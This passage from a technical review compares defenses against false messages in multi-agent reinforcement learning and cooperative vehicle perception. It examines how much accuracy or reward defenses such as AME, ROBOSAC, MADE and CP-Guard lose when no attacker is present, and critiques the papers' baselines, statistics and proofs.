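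Suppose an undefended agent finishes after 40 steps, a defended one after 60 and one without communication after 120. Leaving aside the penalty for touching poison, they score −20, −30 and −60, so the defense appears to make the agent 50% worse. If the designers had instead awarded 0.5 points for every step after the agent finished, the same behavior would score 80, 70 and 40, and the defense would appear to make the agent 12.5% worse. The retained share is 75% and the clean cost is 10 points under both scoring rules, because both measures use differences between scores, which don't change when a constant is added to every score.

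### Unequal training and few repetitions

Researchers can add ROBOSAC or MADE to a trained detector and run the detector on the same frames with and without the defense, so any difference in performance comes from the defense. A fair comparison is harder if the defense changes how agents learn.

In FoodCollector, Sun and colleagues trained ordinary agents for 500 rounds. For the agents trained under attack, they alternated between training the agent and training the attacker every 200 rounds, and repeated this ten times. A difference in clean reward between the two kinds of agent could therefore come from the false messages or from the training schedule. AME, their subset vote, also differs from the ordinary agent in its input, since its network receives two messages instead of eight, or 16 message values instead of 64. Even small training details can matter, as Sun and colleagues found that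 shuffling the order of the messages let agents learn the task in about half as many steps.

One cleaner test for a subset vote is to vary only the subset size k. With eight messages and k = 8, the only possible subset contains every message, so the defended agent is an ordinary agent that reads everything.

Training also involves chance, so two networks that start from different random numbers (seeds) can end up with noticeably different rewards. Sun and colleagues average their results over five seeds. Suppose rewards vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. With five seeds for each method, the 95% confidence interval around the measured clean cost is almost ±15 points, so a true cost of 10 points could easily be indistinguishable from zero. Attack damage is often large enough to detect despite this noise, but clean costs tend to be smaller and may need more seeds.

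### Accuracy per unit of time

Accuracy alone may not capture the full cost of a defense that needs extra computation. On the graphics card that Li and colleagues used, one detection takes 17 milliseconds from the receiver's own data and 27 from fused data. Their dataset has five frames per second, so each frame allows 200 milliseconds, enough to run detection on fused data from about seven groups.

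A laser scanner running at ten frames per second would leave the receiver 100 milliseconds per frame, enough to try only three groups. In the sampling-budget table, a budget of three lowers average precision from 77.3 to 74.8 and the retained share (with the five-helper ceiling) from 78% to 63%. The receiver usually needs fewer tries than its budget allows, but it must also meet the deadline in difficult frames.

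AME's 28 subset votes per step take little compute in FoodCollector because the network is tiny, but on Li and colleagues' hardware, 28 fused detections would take about three quarters of a second.

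## How much reward do defended teams lose in reinforcement-learning tests?

In published reinforcement-learning tests without attackers, results range from defended teams scoring slightly higher than undefended ones to defended teams losing almost the entire score. At least four research groups have run such tests on one defense, the subset vote AME. They disagree about how much reward it loses, and their results cover nearly that whole range.

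### Two verdicts on AME

Sun and colleagues developed AME and tested it in a 2022 preprint, followed by a conference version in 2023. They used FoodCollector with nine agents, InventoryManager with ten, and a task in which nine agents jointly classify a handwritten digit. In the digit task, each agent sees a five-by-five-pixel patch, which it moves around the image for five steps. It sees at most 16% of the image and depends on messages for the rest.

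Sun and colleagues set the subset size to 2 in all three tasks and averaged results over five seeds. They compared AME with an undefended agent, an agent trained under attack and, except in the digit task, an agent that received no messages. With one or two attackers, AME's reward stayed close to its reward without attackers, while the undefended agent sometimes did worse than the agent without messages. In the digit task, AME still classified well when six of the eight incoming messages were random. They concluded that AME can "utilize benign communication well".

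The AME paper shows these rewards only in plots, so it gives no figure for how many points AME loses when there is no attack. Its results suggest that the loss is above zero, because reward without an attack was higher with larger subsets, which are closer to having no defense.

Yu and colleagues judged AME much more harshly when they compared it with their own defense, ADMAC, which weights messages by reliability. They tested teams of five on three tasks: a version of FoodCollector, Predator Prey, and Treasure Hunt, in which each agent knows where its own treasure is but needs a teammate to collect it. For each setting, they trained five models from different seeds and ran 500 test episodes, counting the steps until every agent had finished. The undefended team used TarMAC.

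Yu and colleagues also give only plots. In their discussion, they call AME's performance without attacks "bad" enough to lower its overall result. Adversarial training did slightly worse than no defense when there were no attacks. ADMAC did best overall, and in Predator Prey it beat the undefended team even without attacks. Yu and colleagues did not test a team without communication, so the retained share is unknown for all of these defenses.

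### Why the two tests disagree

The two verdicts differ partly because the papers use different baselines. Sun and colleagues compare AME with an agent that receives no messages, while Yu and colleagues compare it mainly with an undefended team. A defense that kept 60% of the reward gained from communication would look good in the first comparison and poor in the second.

Team size probably matters more. AME's full reward guarantee requires more than half of the message subsets to be free of false messages. With nine agents and two attackers, 15 of the 28 pairs are free of them, so a subset size of 2 works. In a team of five, each receiver gets four messages. If one is false, only three of the six pairs are free of it, which is exactly half and so not enough. The subset size then has to be 1, so the agent never combines two messages in one vote.

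Yu and colleagues do not state which subset size they used, and the size makes a large difference in such a small team. If only one teammate has seen the receiver's food, its message is included in one of four votes when the subset size is 1, but in three of six when it is 2.

A larger team is also more likely to have several agents who know the same thing. Suppose each teammate has a 30% chance of having seen the receiver's food. With a subset size of 2 in the nine-agent team, or 1 in the five-agent team, a report needs three informed teammates to reach a majority of the votes. The chance that at least three have seen the food is 45% with eight teammates and 8% with four.

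Memory also helps the larger team. In Sun and colleagues' version of FoodCollector, every agent keeps the latest message from each teammate, so one vote can combine sightings from different moments. Yu and colleagues don't describe stored messages in their version. Their Treasure Hunt is even harder for a subset vote, because only one agent knows where each treasure is and no teammate can confirm it.

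The scores also respond differently to the same loss. Sun and colleagues report one agent's reward, while Yu and colleagues count the steps until the slowest agent finishes, so one badly delayed agent is enough to give the team a poor score.

Both groups had a stake in how AME performed. Sun and colleagues were proposing the method and chose the tasks and settings for their tests. Yu and colleagues compared it with a method of their own. They trained AME with a variant of REINFORCE, whereas Sun and colleagues had used PPO and, in an additional test, QMIX (all three are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms). Nothing in either paper suggests unfair treatment, but Yu and colleagues had less reason to search for the settings that suit AME best.

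### Later tests with published win rates

Two newer papers give numbers. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, added AME to MAIC, a method in which agents send one another numerical recommendations for actions. They tested it in Hallway, where agents that see only their own position must all reach a goal at the same moment. They also tested it in battles in the game StarCraft, where five agents start in random places and have to gather before they fight, because the enemy easily kills a lone unit.

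The table below gives win rates, in percent, with no attackers present. CroMAC is an earlier defense based on "multi-view certification" of messages, and Herm is Song and colleagues' system. The undefended scores come from the same paper, but from a separate experiment that covered only two of these tasks.

| Task | Undefended MAIC | MAIC with AME | CroMAC | Herm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway-4 | 100 | 5.3 | 99.3 | 100 |
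| Hallway-5 | – | 3.6 | 98.1 | 100 |
| StarCraft, five zealots | 78.8 | 77.8 | 64.5 | 79.0 |
| StarCraft, five marines | – | 48.9 | 16.3 | 67.2 |

With no attack, AME lowers the team's performance by 94.7 points in Hallway-4 and by 1 point in the zealot battle, where the drop is within the paper's reported spread. The same group ran both tests with the same communication method, so the gap can be explained by the task but not by differences in tuning between research groups. Song and colleagues attribute AME's failure in Hallway to every message being essential there, since an agent cannot time its arrival without knowing where all the others are. Units that have gathered for a fight see many of the same enemies, so losing a message probably does them little harm.

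The result is more surprising because this version of AME discards few messages. Song and colleagues let each vote use all but one or two of the incoming messages, which in a team of five is more messages than the guarantee allows. Some of the loss in Hallway may come from training, because a team that almost never wins gets little signal to learn from. AME also gave no protection in Hallway, where the team won no games under any gradient-based attack in the test.

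CroMAC shows the reverse pattern, with almost perfect scores in Hallway and poor ones in StarCraft. Song and colleagues do not report how its underlying communication method performs without the defense, so it is unclear how much the defense lowers performance when there is no attack. CroMAC's 16.3% win rate in the marine battle without an attack could be low because of the defense or because the underlying method is weak at that task. Under the strongest one-step attack, its win rate there fell to 0.5%, compared with 15.1% for AME and 18.6% for Herm.

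The other paper, *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025), presents DMAC, a form of adversarial training that targets the most important channels between agents, and compares it with AME, another defense. The base methods are T2MAC and I2C, in which agents learn when to communicate with each teammate. The table shows T2MAC's win rates in percent, without attackers and under an attack trained by reinforcement learning.

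| Task (agents) | No defense, clean | AME, clean | DMAC, clean | No defense, attacked | AME, attacked | DMAC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft (9) | 81.2 | 82.2 | 83.7 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 60.4 |
| Cooperative Navigation (7) | 87.4 | 88.3 | 89.5 | 30.1 | 42.4 | 62.7 |
| Traffic Junction (10) | 91.7 | 91.9 | 93.8 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 70.4 |
| Predator Prey (8) | 88.6 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 37.9 | 40.5 | 66.3 |

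Here AME does not lower the team's score when there is no attacker. The team with AME scores 0.2 to 1.0 points higher than the undefended team when both use T2MAC, and 0.2 to 2.1 points higher when both use I2C. But AME gives little protection. In StarCraft, the team with AME wins 82.2% of its games without an attacker and 37.6% with one. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that AME's reward hardly changed as long as the attacker stayed within the budget.

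A large subset size would explain both results, because it makes AME behave much like an undefended agent. Alternatively, the attacker may have changed more messages than AME was set up to withstand. The paper's main text gives neither the subset size nor the number of altered messages, so these figures do not establish that AME protects a team without reducing its reward.

The four tests support what AME's design suggests. Teams using it lose little reward when their messages overlap or when each vote includes most of the messages, but they can lose nearly all of it when each message contains information that no others do. Yu and colleagues' conclusion seems right for small teams with exclusive information, but it shouldn't be applied to a task like InventoryManager.

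### Training agents to depend less on messages

There is less evidence on ordinary adversarial training, and again the two older papers disagree. Yu and colleagues found that teams trained this way finished faster than undefended ones under strong attacks but performed slightly worse without an attack. Sun and colleagues found no improvement in robustness over an undefended agent. They suspect that their agents had trouble adapting because the team was large, any channel could be the false one, and the attacker could change a message completely. If they are right, adversarial training could make a large team perform worse without an attack and no better under one. Neither paper gives a number for the loss without an attack.

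Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, train agents to depend less on messages. They define a teammate's power over an agent as the difference between the reward the agent expects after the actual message and the reward it would expect after the worst possible one. During training, they penalize the agent in proportion to this difference, so it learns to prefer behavior that a false message cannot disrupt much. They say that such behavior "may come at the cost of expected utility" and that designers must judge whether the resulting performance is acceptable.

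In one of their two tasks, a red and a blue agent each have a door, and the team's reward is higher the sooner both doors are open. A third agent tells the blue agent whether the red one is cooperating. Without the penalty, the blue agent trusts the message and opens its door at once, so the episode takes two steps and the reward is 1. With the penalty, the episode takes three steps, and the task's formula gives a reward of one half. The recorded training reward with the penalty was 0.464. When the messages were hostile, the agent trained with the penalty received a reward of 0.497, compared with 0.368 for one trained without it.

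On these figures, the agent loses about half of its clean reward and gains 0.13 under attack. The comparison is questionable, however, because Piazza and colleagues label the run with the penalty as cooperative but list the red agent's reward as exactly the negative of the blue agent's, which is how they score a hostile red agent. If the red agent was hostile in that run, the penalty may not have caused the extra step.

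The other task is a version of Predator Prey in which three predators look for one prey. The team trained without the penalty succeeded every time with honest messages, 84% of the time with messages switched off, and never in the competitive setting. The team trained with the penalty succeeded every time in all three cases, so the penalty did not lower the success rate when messages were honest.

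This task leaves very little room for a defense to lower the success rate, though. The grid has only 25 cells, a predator sees one cell in every direction, and an episode lasts up to 20 steps. A predator that walks once around the central cell sees the whole grid, so it can find a stationary prey on its own with time to spare. Messages can speed up the search, but the success rate does not measure speed. Piazza and colleagues avoid expected reward as a measure because the penalty changes it. A count of steps would have avoided that problem and could have revealed a slowdown. Piazza and colleagues also do not say how many seeds they used.

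### When the defended team does better

An ideal agent can't gain from losing honest information, because it can ignore any message that doesn't help it. So if a defended team beats an undefended one when nobody is attacking, the undefended team must have been using its messages badly, or the two teams differ in some other way.

Yu and colleagues attribute ADMAC's advantage over TarMAC in Predator Prey when no messages are attacked to its architecture. ADMAC's network processes each message separately, whereas TarMAC blends the messages before choosing an action. This difference affects how the agent learns even when every message is honest.

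The clean performance ADMAC loses to its defense is therefore the difference between how its network performs with every reliability weight fixed at 1 and how it performs with the weights switched on. Yu and colleagues built the version without reliability weights and conclude that the new structure does not lower baseline performance, but they do not discuss how much the weights lower clean performance. ADMAC could still outperform TarMAC in Predator Prey even if the weights slow its team down.

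DMAC's higher clean win rates are more likely due to its training. They are 2.1 to 2.5 points above the undefended team's with T2MAC, and 2.5 to 5.7 points above with I2C. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* attributes the gap to the original policies, which relied too heavily on a few channels. With T2MAC, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication. DMAC trains an adversary to block the most important channels and then retrains the team under those blockages, so the agents have to find other ways to share information. In StarCraft, this spread communication more evenly across the channels without increasing the total.

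That could be a real improvement in how the team communicates. But the retrained team also trained for longer than the team it is compared with, and the main text includes no comparison with a team that trained equally long without blocked channels. It also does not report the number of seeds or margins of error. AME's small gains in the same experiments may have a similar source, since an agent that trains on random subsets of messages cannot learn to depend on any one teammate. Most of these eight gains are small enough individually to be chance, but all of them are positive.

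Song and colleagues changed one component of Herm at a time, so its results can be examined in more detail. Herm uses fixed rules to build each message from random number patterns that stand for objects, their properties and their values, and it does not discard suspicious messages. Each message is a list of 64 to 256 numbers, with every piece of information spread over the whole list, so noise in some of the numbers should do limited damage. Song and colleagues call these symbolic messages. In plots averaged over four seeds, Herm beats several undefended communication methods when there is no noise.

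To find out where the advantage comes from, they replaced the symbolic messages with ones from a trained neural network and left the rest of the system unchanged. The table shows the scores in a foraging task on two grid sizes.

| Grid | Messages | No noise | Strongest noise | Points lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | Symbolic | 99.1 | 84.7 | 14.4 |
| 9 × 9 | Neural | 94.8 | 80.5 | 14.3 |
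| 11 × 11 | Symbolic | 96.1 | 81.8 | 14.3 |
| 11 × 11 | Neural | 74.3 | 60.3 | 14.0 |

Symbolic messages score higher in every row, by more than 20 points on the larger grid, but noise lowers scores by about 14 points with either kind of message. In this test, then, the symbolic format made the team better at the task but hardly any better at withstanding noise. Nearly all of the format's 21.5-point lead under noise on the larger grid was already there without noise, so looking only at the scores under noise would overstate how much protection it gives.

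Another of their experiments does isolate the effect of protection. They took an already trained MAIC team and converted its messages into symbolic form for transmission, and the receiver converted them back. The agents' decision rules stayed the same, so any change in the win rate came from the conversion. In the zealot battle, the clean win rate fell 8.2 points, from 78.8% to 70.6%, because the conversion was not perfectly accurate. Under the strongest noise, the win rate rose 18 points, from 16.6% to 34.6%.

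In Hallway-4, the converted team's win rate depended on message length. With 256 numbers per message, it won 98.4% of clean episodes and 44.6% under the strongest noise. With 1,024 numbers, it won every episode in both conditions, while the unconverted team fell to 20% under the strongest noise. The converted team lost no reward in that case, but its messages were four times as long.

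## How much accuracy do defended vehicles lose in shared perception?

In tests of ROBOSAC and MADE with only honest teammates, the defended cars lost between zero and 4.4 points of average precision. Papers on newer defenses mostly give scores under attack, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy was lost because the defense discarded honest information and how much was lost to the attack itself.

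### ROBOSAC and MADE

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared ROBOSAC with adversarial training on V2X-Sim, in a scene where one of a car's five teammates is an attacker. They used two gradient-based attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters the feature map in many small steps and keeps every change within a fixed limit. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that still causes errors. The retained shares below are calculated from their scores, with the score for five honest teammates as the upper bound.

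| Run | Average precision at overlap 0.5 | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, all teammates honest | 81.8 | 100% |
| ROBOSAC under PGD | 77.9 | 78% |
| Trained on PGD, tested on PGD | 75.6 | 65% |
| ROBOSAC under C&W | 74.5 | 59% |
| Own sensors only | 64.1 | 0% |
| Undefended under PGD | 44.2 | below 0% |
| Trained on PGD, tested on C&W | 43.2 | below 0% |

Li and colleagues call ROBOSAC's results under two attacks comparable. The scores are only 3.4 points apart, but under one attack the car loses about a fifth of the accuracy it gains from communication, and under the other about two fifths. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the attacking teammate no longer contributes honest data. Adversarial training does much worse against an attack it was not trained for, leaving the car 21 points below one that ignores its teammates. The table has no score for the adversarially trained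 detector with honest messages, so the accuracy it loses when there is no attack is unknown.

It also has no score for ROBOSAC without an attacker. Zhao and colleagues measured that score later that year, when they compared ROBOSAC with MADE on V2X-Sim scenes with four vehicles and on DAIR-V2X, where the only teammate is a roadside sensor. They also tested each of MADE's two checks alone. In the next table, every teammate is honest. The own-sensors score for V2X-Sim comes from a run in which an oracle removed all three teammates.

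| Defense | V2X-Sim | Clean cost | Retained share | DAIR-V2X | Clean cost | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | – | 100% | 64.97 | – | 100% |
| ROBOSAC | 59.54 | 2.28 | 81% | 64.97 | 0.00 | 100% |
| MADE, match loss only | 61.91 | −0.09 | 101% | 64.87 | 0.10 | 98% |
| MADE, reconstruction loss only | 60.38 | 1.44 | 88% | 60.16 | 4.81 | 13% |
| MADE, both | 61.10 | 0.72 | 94% | 60.58 | 4.39 | 21% |
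| Own sensors only | 49.56 | 12.26 | 0% | 59.43 | 5.54 | 0% |

When there is no attack, ROBOSAC loses only a modest amount of accuracy on V2X-Sim, partly because the car can lose a teammate and keep most of the benefit of sharing. In other runs by Zhao and colleagues, a car scored 57.40 with one honest teammate and 59.76 with two. The first teammate provides almost two thirds of the gain from sharing, and losing one of three lowers the score by about 2 points. ROBOSAC's 59.54 is close to the score with two teammates, as expected if it sampled groups of two, but Zhao and colleagues do not state the group size.

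On DAIR-V2X, ROBOSAC loses no accuracy when there is no attack, but it gives little protection when there is one. Its clean score matches the undefended score to two decimal places, so its agreement check probably accepted the roadside sensor in nearly every frame. Under attack it scores between 42.19 and 47.75, well below the 59.43 the car would get alone.

MADE has the opposite problem on this dataset, and its reconstruction loss causes it. The car keeps 98% of the gain with the match loss alone, but only 21% once the reconstruction loss is added. MADE's target false-alarm rate is 5%, and dropping the sensor in a random 5% of frames would lower average precision by only about 0.3 points. Either the real rate was many times higher, or MADE dropped the sensor in the frames where it helped most. Zhao and colleagues report false-alarm rates only for V2X-Sim.

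Even on V2X-Sim, the false-alarm rates are a poor guide to the accuracy lost. The match loss alone flags 12% to 15% of honest teammates, and the reconstruction loss alone flags 1.5% to 2.5%. If each dropped teammates at random, accuracy would fall by roughly 0.8 points with the match loss and 0.1 with the reconstruction loss. In the test, accuracy rose by 0.09 points with the match loss and fell by 1.44 with the reconstruction loss. The test covers only three scenes and has no error margins, but the pattern makes sense because a teammate that reveals hidden cars hardly raises the match loss, while its unusual viewpoint can raise the reconstruction loss. The few honest teammates that the reconstruction loss removes may therefore be unusually valuable.

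The oracle's score with two honest teammates is the fair upper limit for a defense under attack on V2X-Sim. Measured against that limit, MADE keeps 88% of the gain from cooperation under a medium-strength attack and 87% under a strong one, but only 72% under a weak one. MADE loses more under the weak attack because it detects only 59% of the attackers, compared with about 95% under the other two.

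### CP-Guard, class by class

*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) studies a different task, in which the car labels every cell of a map of its surroundings as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. The car splits its teammates into two random groups and compares the map it makes with each group's help to the map it makes from its own sensors alone. If the two maps agree well enough, it accepts the whole group; otherwise, it splits the group again and repeats the check. It can therefore keep every honest teammate, whereas ROBOSAC stops at a preset number.

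The table gives intersection over union on V2X-Sim in percent, with the retained share in brackets.

| Class | Undefended, all honest | CP-Guard under PGD | CP-Guard under C&W | Own sensors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 55.58 | 52.84 (68%) | 49.22 (25%) | 47.06 |
| Road | 69.60 | 68.41 (78%) | 65.58 (27%) | 64.07 |
| Sidewalk | 48.20 | 46.41 (69%) | 44.08 (28%) | 42.46 |
| Terrain | 47.33 | 46.73 (83%) | 44.76 (28%) | 43.78 |
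| Vegetation | 41.02 | 40.16 (77%) | 39.10 (48%) | 37.32 |
| Pedestrian | 21.67 | 20.48 (below 0%) | 20.83 (below 0%) | 21.21 |
| Buildings | 29.34 | 29.01 (–) | 30.12 (–) | 30.51 |
| Mean over classes | 40.45 | 39.34 (67%) | 37.95 (26%) | 37.09 |

Under C&W, the defended car scores less than one point higher on average than a car driving alone. On pedestrians and buildings it scores lower than the single car under C&W, PGD and a third, one-step attack. Even a fully honest team labels buildings less accurately than a single car does, so the defense does not explain that loss. For pedestrians, honest messages add 0.46 points to the single car's score, while the defended car scores 0.4 to 0.7 points below it. Differences this small could be noise, but there is no evidence in the table that shared messages help a defended car label pedestrians.

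CP-Guard's weak result under C&W may come from rejecting much of the honest teammates' help along with most of the attacks. Hu and colleagues attribute the result to an attack that is hard to detect, but the scores for individual classes suggest this other explanation. When the car has no defense, C&W lowers the score for buildings from 29.34 to 24.27. That score should also fall if many attacks were getting past CP-Guard, but it rises to 30.12, close to what the car gets alone. Most other classes also score about what they would if the car used its teammates only a quarter of the time.

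Hu and colleagues' threshold tests support this reading. CP-Guard accepts a group when a similarity score exceeds a threshold, normally 0.08. When they raised it to 0.12 under PGD, the accuracy scores for each class became almost identical to those under C&W, and they conclude that at such settings the car begins to reject honest teammates. At 0.15, the mean falls to 37.52 and the retained share to 13%. A threshold of 0.02 lets attacks through, and the mean falls to 25.97, far below that of a single car. The usable range is narrow. They chose 0.08 because it worked best against PGD in these same tests, so the PGD column probably overstates how well the defense works.

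The paper does not report CP-Guard's score without an attacker, its false-alarm rate or its frame rate. It also does not state how many vehicles or attackers the accuracy tests included.

### Defenses from 2025 and 2026

Checking detected objects or labeled maps takes time because the receiver has to run the detector repeatedly. In *CP-Guard+*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead check the feature maps directly. The receiver subtracts a teammate's map from its own and passes the difference to a neural network that classifies it as honest or malicious. They trained the network on CP-GuardBench, a new labeled dataset they built from V2X-Sim by attacking some of the maps.

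False-alarm rates on this dataset range from 0% to 0.17%, or at most two mistakes in roughly 1,170 honest maps. The rate stayed below 1% when Hu and colleagues tested on a type of attack they had left out of the training data. But the honest test maps come from the same simulated dataset as the training maps, and an unfamiliar road could produce differences that the network was not trained on. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that complex environments may cause false alarms.

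They then tested accuracy on V2X-Sim under PGD, C&W and BIM attacks (BIM is closely related to PGD). The scores below are averages over the three attacks, with one attacker and the weaker of two attack strengths.

| Run | Overlap 0.5 | Overlap 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, all honest | 79.94 | 78.40 |
| CP-Guard+ | 71.88 | 69.92 |
| MADE | 65.33 | 45.47 |
| ROBOSAC | 62.21 | 42.90 |
| Undefended under attack | 25.15 | 23.59 |

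CP-Guard+ scores 8 points below the honest team at an overlap of 0.5. The paper does not report a score for a car driving alone, so readers can't tell whether this loss is a small or large part of the gain from communication. It also does not report a score for CP-Guard+ without an attacker.

The detection rates do not explain the size of the drop. On CP-GuardBench, the network catches every PGD and C&W attacker at both strengths. A receiver that always removes the attacker should be equally accurate at both strengths. But in the driving test, doubling the strength lowers the score from 72.89 to 69.50 under PGD and from 69.41 to 60.64 under C&W. Some attacks must be getting through, or the receiver must be rejecting more honest teammates than it does on the benchmark. Under the stronger C&W attack, MADE scores 64.74, which is higher than CP-Guard+.

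The scores for the rival defenses MADE and ROBOSAC at an overlap threshold of 0.7 are also suspicious. Both lose about 20 points when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while every other row loses 2 points or less. ROBOSAC lost 2.3 points in Li and colleagues' own test. These defenses only choose which teammates to use, so they shouldn't make the boxes so much less exact. A difference in the detector or its settings is a more likely cause, so the reported 54% lead over MADE at 0.7 may have little to do with the defense.

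*CP-uniGuard* extends CP-Guard to object detection and adds a threshold that adjusts itself during use. On V2X-Sim, its average precision is 80.4 under PGD attacks and 80.2 under C&W attacks, compared with 81.8 for an honest team and 64.1 for a single car. It therefore retains 92% and 91% of the gain from cooperation, the highest shares of any defense in these papers.

The comparison is not fair, though. The two reference scores, and all the scores for ROBOSAC and adversarial training, are identical to those Li and colleagues published in 2023. Their detector averages the feature maps, and their attacker could change each number by up to 0.5. *CP-uniGuard* uses a different fusion method, V2VNet, and limits the attacker to 0.1. A better detector or a weaker attack could account for some or all of its lead over ROBOSAC, which also makes the 92% unreliable.

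*CP-uniGuard* reports a score of 58.31 on DAIR-V2X, against an upper bound of 59.43 that it describes as the score without an attack. That upper bound is almost certainly the score of the car using only its own sensors, because Zhao and colleagues' oracle scored exactly 59.43 after removing the roadside sensor, and the undefended and ROBOSAC scores also match their table. If so, the baseline is mislabeled, and the defended car scores 1.1 points lower than one that ignores its only teammate. *CP-uniGuard*'s table also omits MADE, which scored 59.15 in what appears to be the same test.

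*CP-uniGuard* doesn't measure false alarms, or accuracy when there are no attackers. It claims to prove that its threshold keeps false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 5%, but the proof contains an error. The threshold is halfway between the 95th percentile of recent honest similarity scores and the 5th percentile of recent scores from groups with an attacker. The proof assumes that only 5% of honest scores are below the 95th percentile, when 95% are. With this corrected, the proof shows only that the receiver rejects at most 95% of honest groups. The threshold may still work well in practice, but the false-alarm rate would have to be measured.

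The two defenses from 2026 are hard to place on the same scale. PRBI (pseudo-random Bayesian inference), published in March for vehicles that cannot trust even their own sensors, keeps 52% of the accuracy gained from communication when two of five vehicles are malicious. The GLST paper, published in July, gives no score for a car working alone, so the share that GLST keeps can't be calculated. Both papers give attack-free scores only for undefended teams, so the accuracy each defense loses when there are no attackers is also unknown.

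### Running time

A car that has to wait for its defense works with older information. The published speeds are below.

| Defense | Measured by | Graphics card | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC, team changes every frame | Li and colleagues | RTX 3090 | 14.2 frames per second |
| ROBOSAC, compared with previous frame | Li and colleagues | RTX 3090 | 19.2 frames per second |
| ROBOSAC, fixed team | Li and colleagues | RTX 3090 | 36.8 frames per second |
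| ROBOSAC | Hu and colleagues | RTX A5000 | 20.8 frames per second |
| MADE | Hu and colleagues | RTX A5000 | 56.9 frames per second |
| CP-Guard+ | Hu and colleagues | RTX A5000 | 70.4 frames per second |
| ROBOSAC, five agents | *CP-uniGuard* | RTX A5000 | 1.62 seconds per group check |
| CP-uniGuard, five agents | *CP-uniGuard* | RTX A5000 | 1.71 seconds per group check |

Without a defense, Li and colleagues' detector handles about 37 frames of fused data per second. With the ROBOSAC defense and a fixed team, it runs almost as fast, because the receiver only has to find honest teammates once. If the team keeps changing, each frame takes about 70 milliseconds instead of 27. A car going 50 kilometers per hour travels about 60 centimeters in the extra time.

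The version of ROBOSAC that compares each result with the previous frame recovers some of the lost time, but it is less accurate. Average precision falls from 77.5 to 75.8, which is roughly a tenth of the gain from communication. The share of frames in which the receiver finds three honest teammates within its sampling budget falls from 98% to 85%.

Speeds reported in different papers cannot be compared. MADE has to run a fused detection for every teammate, yet Hu and colleagues report a higher frame rate for it than Li and colleagues measured for a single fused detection. They must have timed different things or run several detections at once. The gap between speeds given in frames per second and those given in seconds per group check is even larger. If a check took 1.71 seconds, a car at 50 kilometers per hour would travel 24 meters before it finished, and the defense would be too slow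 to use in traffic.

The only available measure of CP-Guard's speed is the number of checks it needs. With 40% attackers, it needs 6.6 checks on average and never more than 8, while ROBOSAC averages 10.4 and once needed 39. With 80% attackers, ROBOSAC needs fewer checks than CP-Guard, 4.7 compared with 8.

### Objects that only a teammate can see

Average precision barely registers the loss of a few hidden objects, even though those are the main reason vehicles cooperate.

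Suppose a set of frames contains 100 cars, 90 in the receiver's view and 10 hidden from it. Suppose also that the detector never reports a car that isn't there, so its average precision is the share of cars it finds.

| Run, all messages honest | Visible cars found | Hidden cars found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 92 |
| Defended | 84 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 86 |
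| Own sensors only | 78 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 78 |

The clean cost is only 6 points, but the receiver misses three quarters of the hidden cars that its teammates had revealed. The retained share, 57%, shows this loss more clearly but still understates it. It also counts the help teammates give with cars that the receiver sees poorly, and in this example the defense preserves all of that help.

ROBOSAC's agreement check could easily produce this pattern. It accepts messages that raise the receiver's confidence in cars it has already detected, but it can reject messages that reveal several cars hidden from it.

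Researchers could test for this by scoring hidden objects separately, such as those that the receiver's laser scanner hits at only a few points or not at all. None of the papers on ROBOSAC, MADE, CP-Guard, CP-Guard+ and CP-uniGuard does so. CP-Guard's scores by class come closest, but its pedestrian and vehicle scores each combine visible and hidden objects.

A defended vehicle may lose the most accuracy when something blocks its own sensors. *CP-uniGuard* lists as a limitation that the vehicle's view will then differ sharply from that of honest teammates, and the defense may classify them as malicious. That would leave the vehicle relying on its blocked sensors.

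## What does it cost to assume too many attackers, or too few?

Developers must decide how many attackers to expect before they deploy AME. The basic version of ROBOSAC also needs an assumed share of attackers, although Li and colleagues offer a procedure for estimating it during use. Without such an estimate, developers have to guess, because a receiver cannot see which messages are false. If they guess too high, the team gives up honest information to guard against attackers that do not exist. If they guess too low, attackers may get through, or the receiver may lose its honest teammates' help as well.

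### How the attacker budget sets the subset size

In AME, the attacker budget C limits k, the number of messages behind each vote. Sun and colleagues require the subsets without false messages to outnumber the rest. If binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of n, the condition is:

binom(N−1−C, k) > ½ · binom(N−1, k)

The left side counts the subsets that contain only honest messages, and the right side is half of all subsets. With two false messages among eight, k = 2 meets the condition because 15 of the 28 pairs contain only honest messages, but k = 3 fails because only 20 of the 56 triples do. For eight messages, the largest allowed k is 3 with one assumed attacker, 2 with two attackers and 1 with three attackers.

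With a single attacker, a random subset of k messages misses the false one with probability 1 − k/(N−1), so the condition reduces to k being less than half the number of messages. A team of five, with four messages per receiver, therefore has to use k = 1 even for the smallest possible budget.

Sun and colleagues trained agents with different values of k and measured their reward with no attackers and with two. In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, a larger k raised the reward without attackers but weakened the protection against them. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest k that meets the condition, which was 2 in both tasks. Agents with a larger k still did better under attack than undefended agents, even though the guarantee no longer covered them.

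### How many teammates must know a fact

When the receiver chooses from a fixed list of actions, the certificate also depends on how many votes the winning action gets. With eight messages, k = 2 and C = 2, the attackers can influence 28 − 15 = 13 pairs, so an action needs at least 14 votes to guarantee that one came from a fully honest pair. The receiver can check whether the certificate covers its decision at every step by counting the votes.

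This requirement affects facts that only a few teammates know. If two honest teammates report a fact, it appears in 13 pairs, one short of the 14 votes needed for a certificate. If a third teammate also reports it, it appears in 18. The same shortfall occurs with any team size and any k, because C honest senders appear in as many subsets as C attackers would, and a certified action needs more votes than that. A fact known to C or fewer honest teammates therefore cannot certify an action by itself. The action can still win without a certificate, or with one if other information also supports it.

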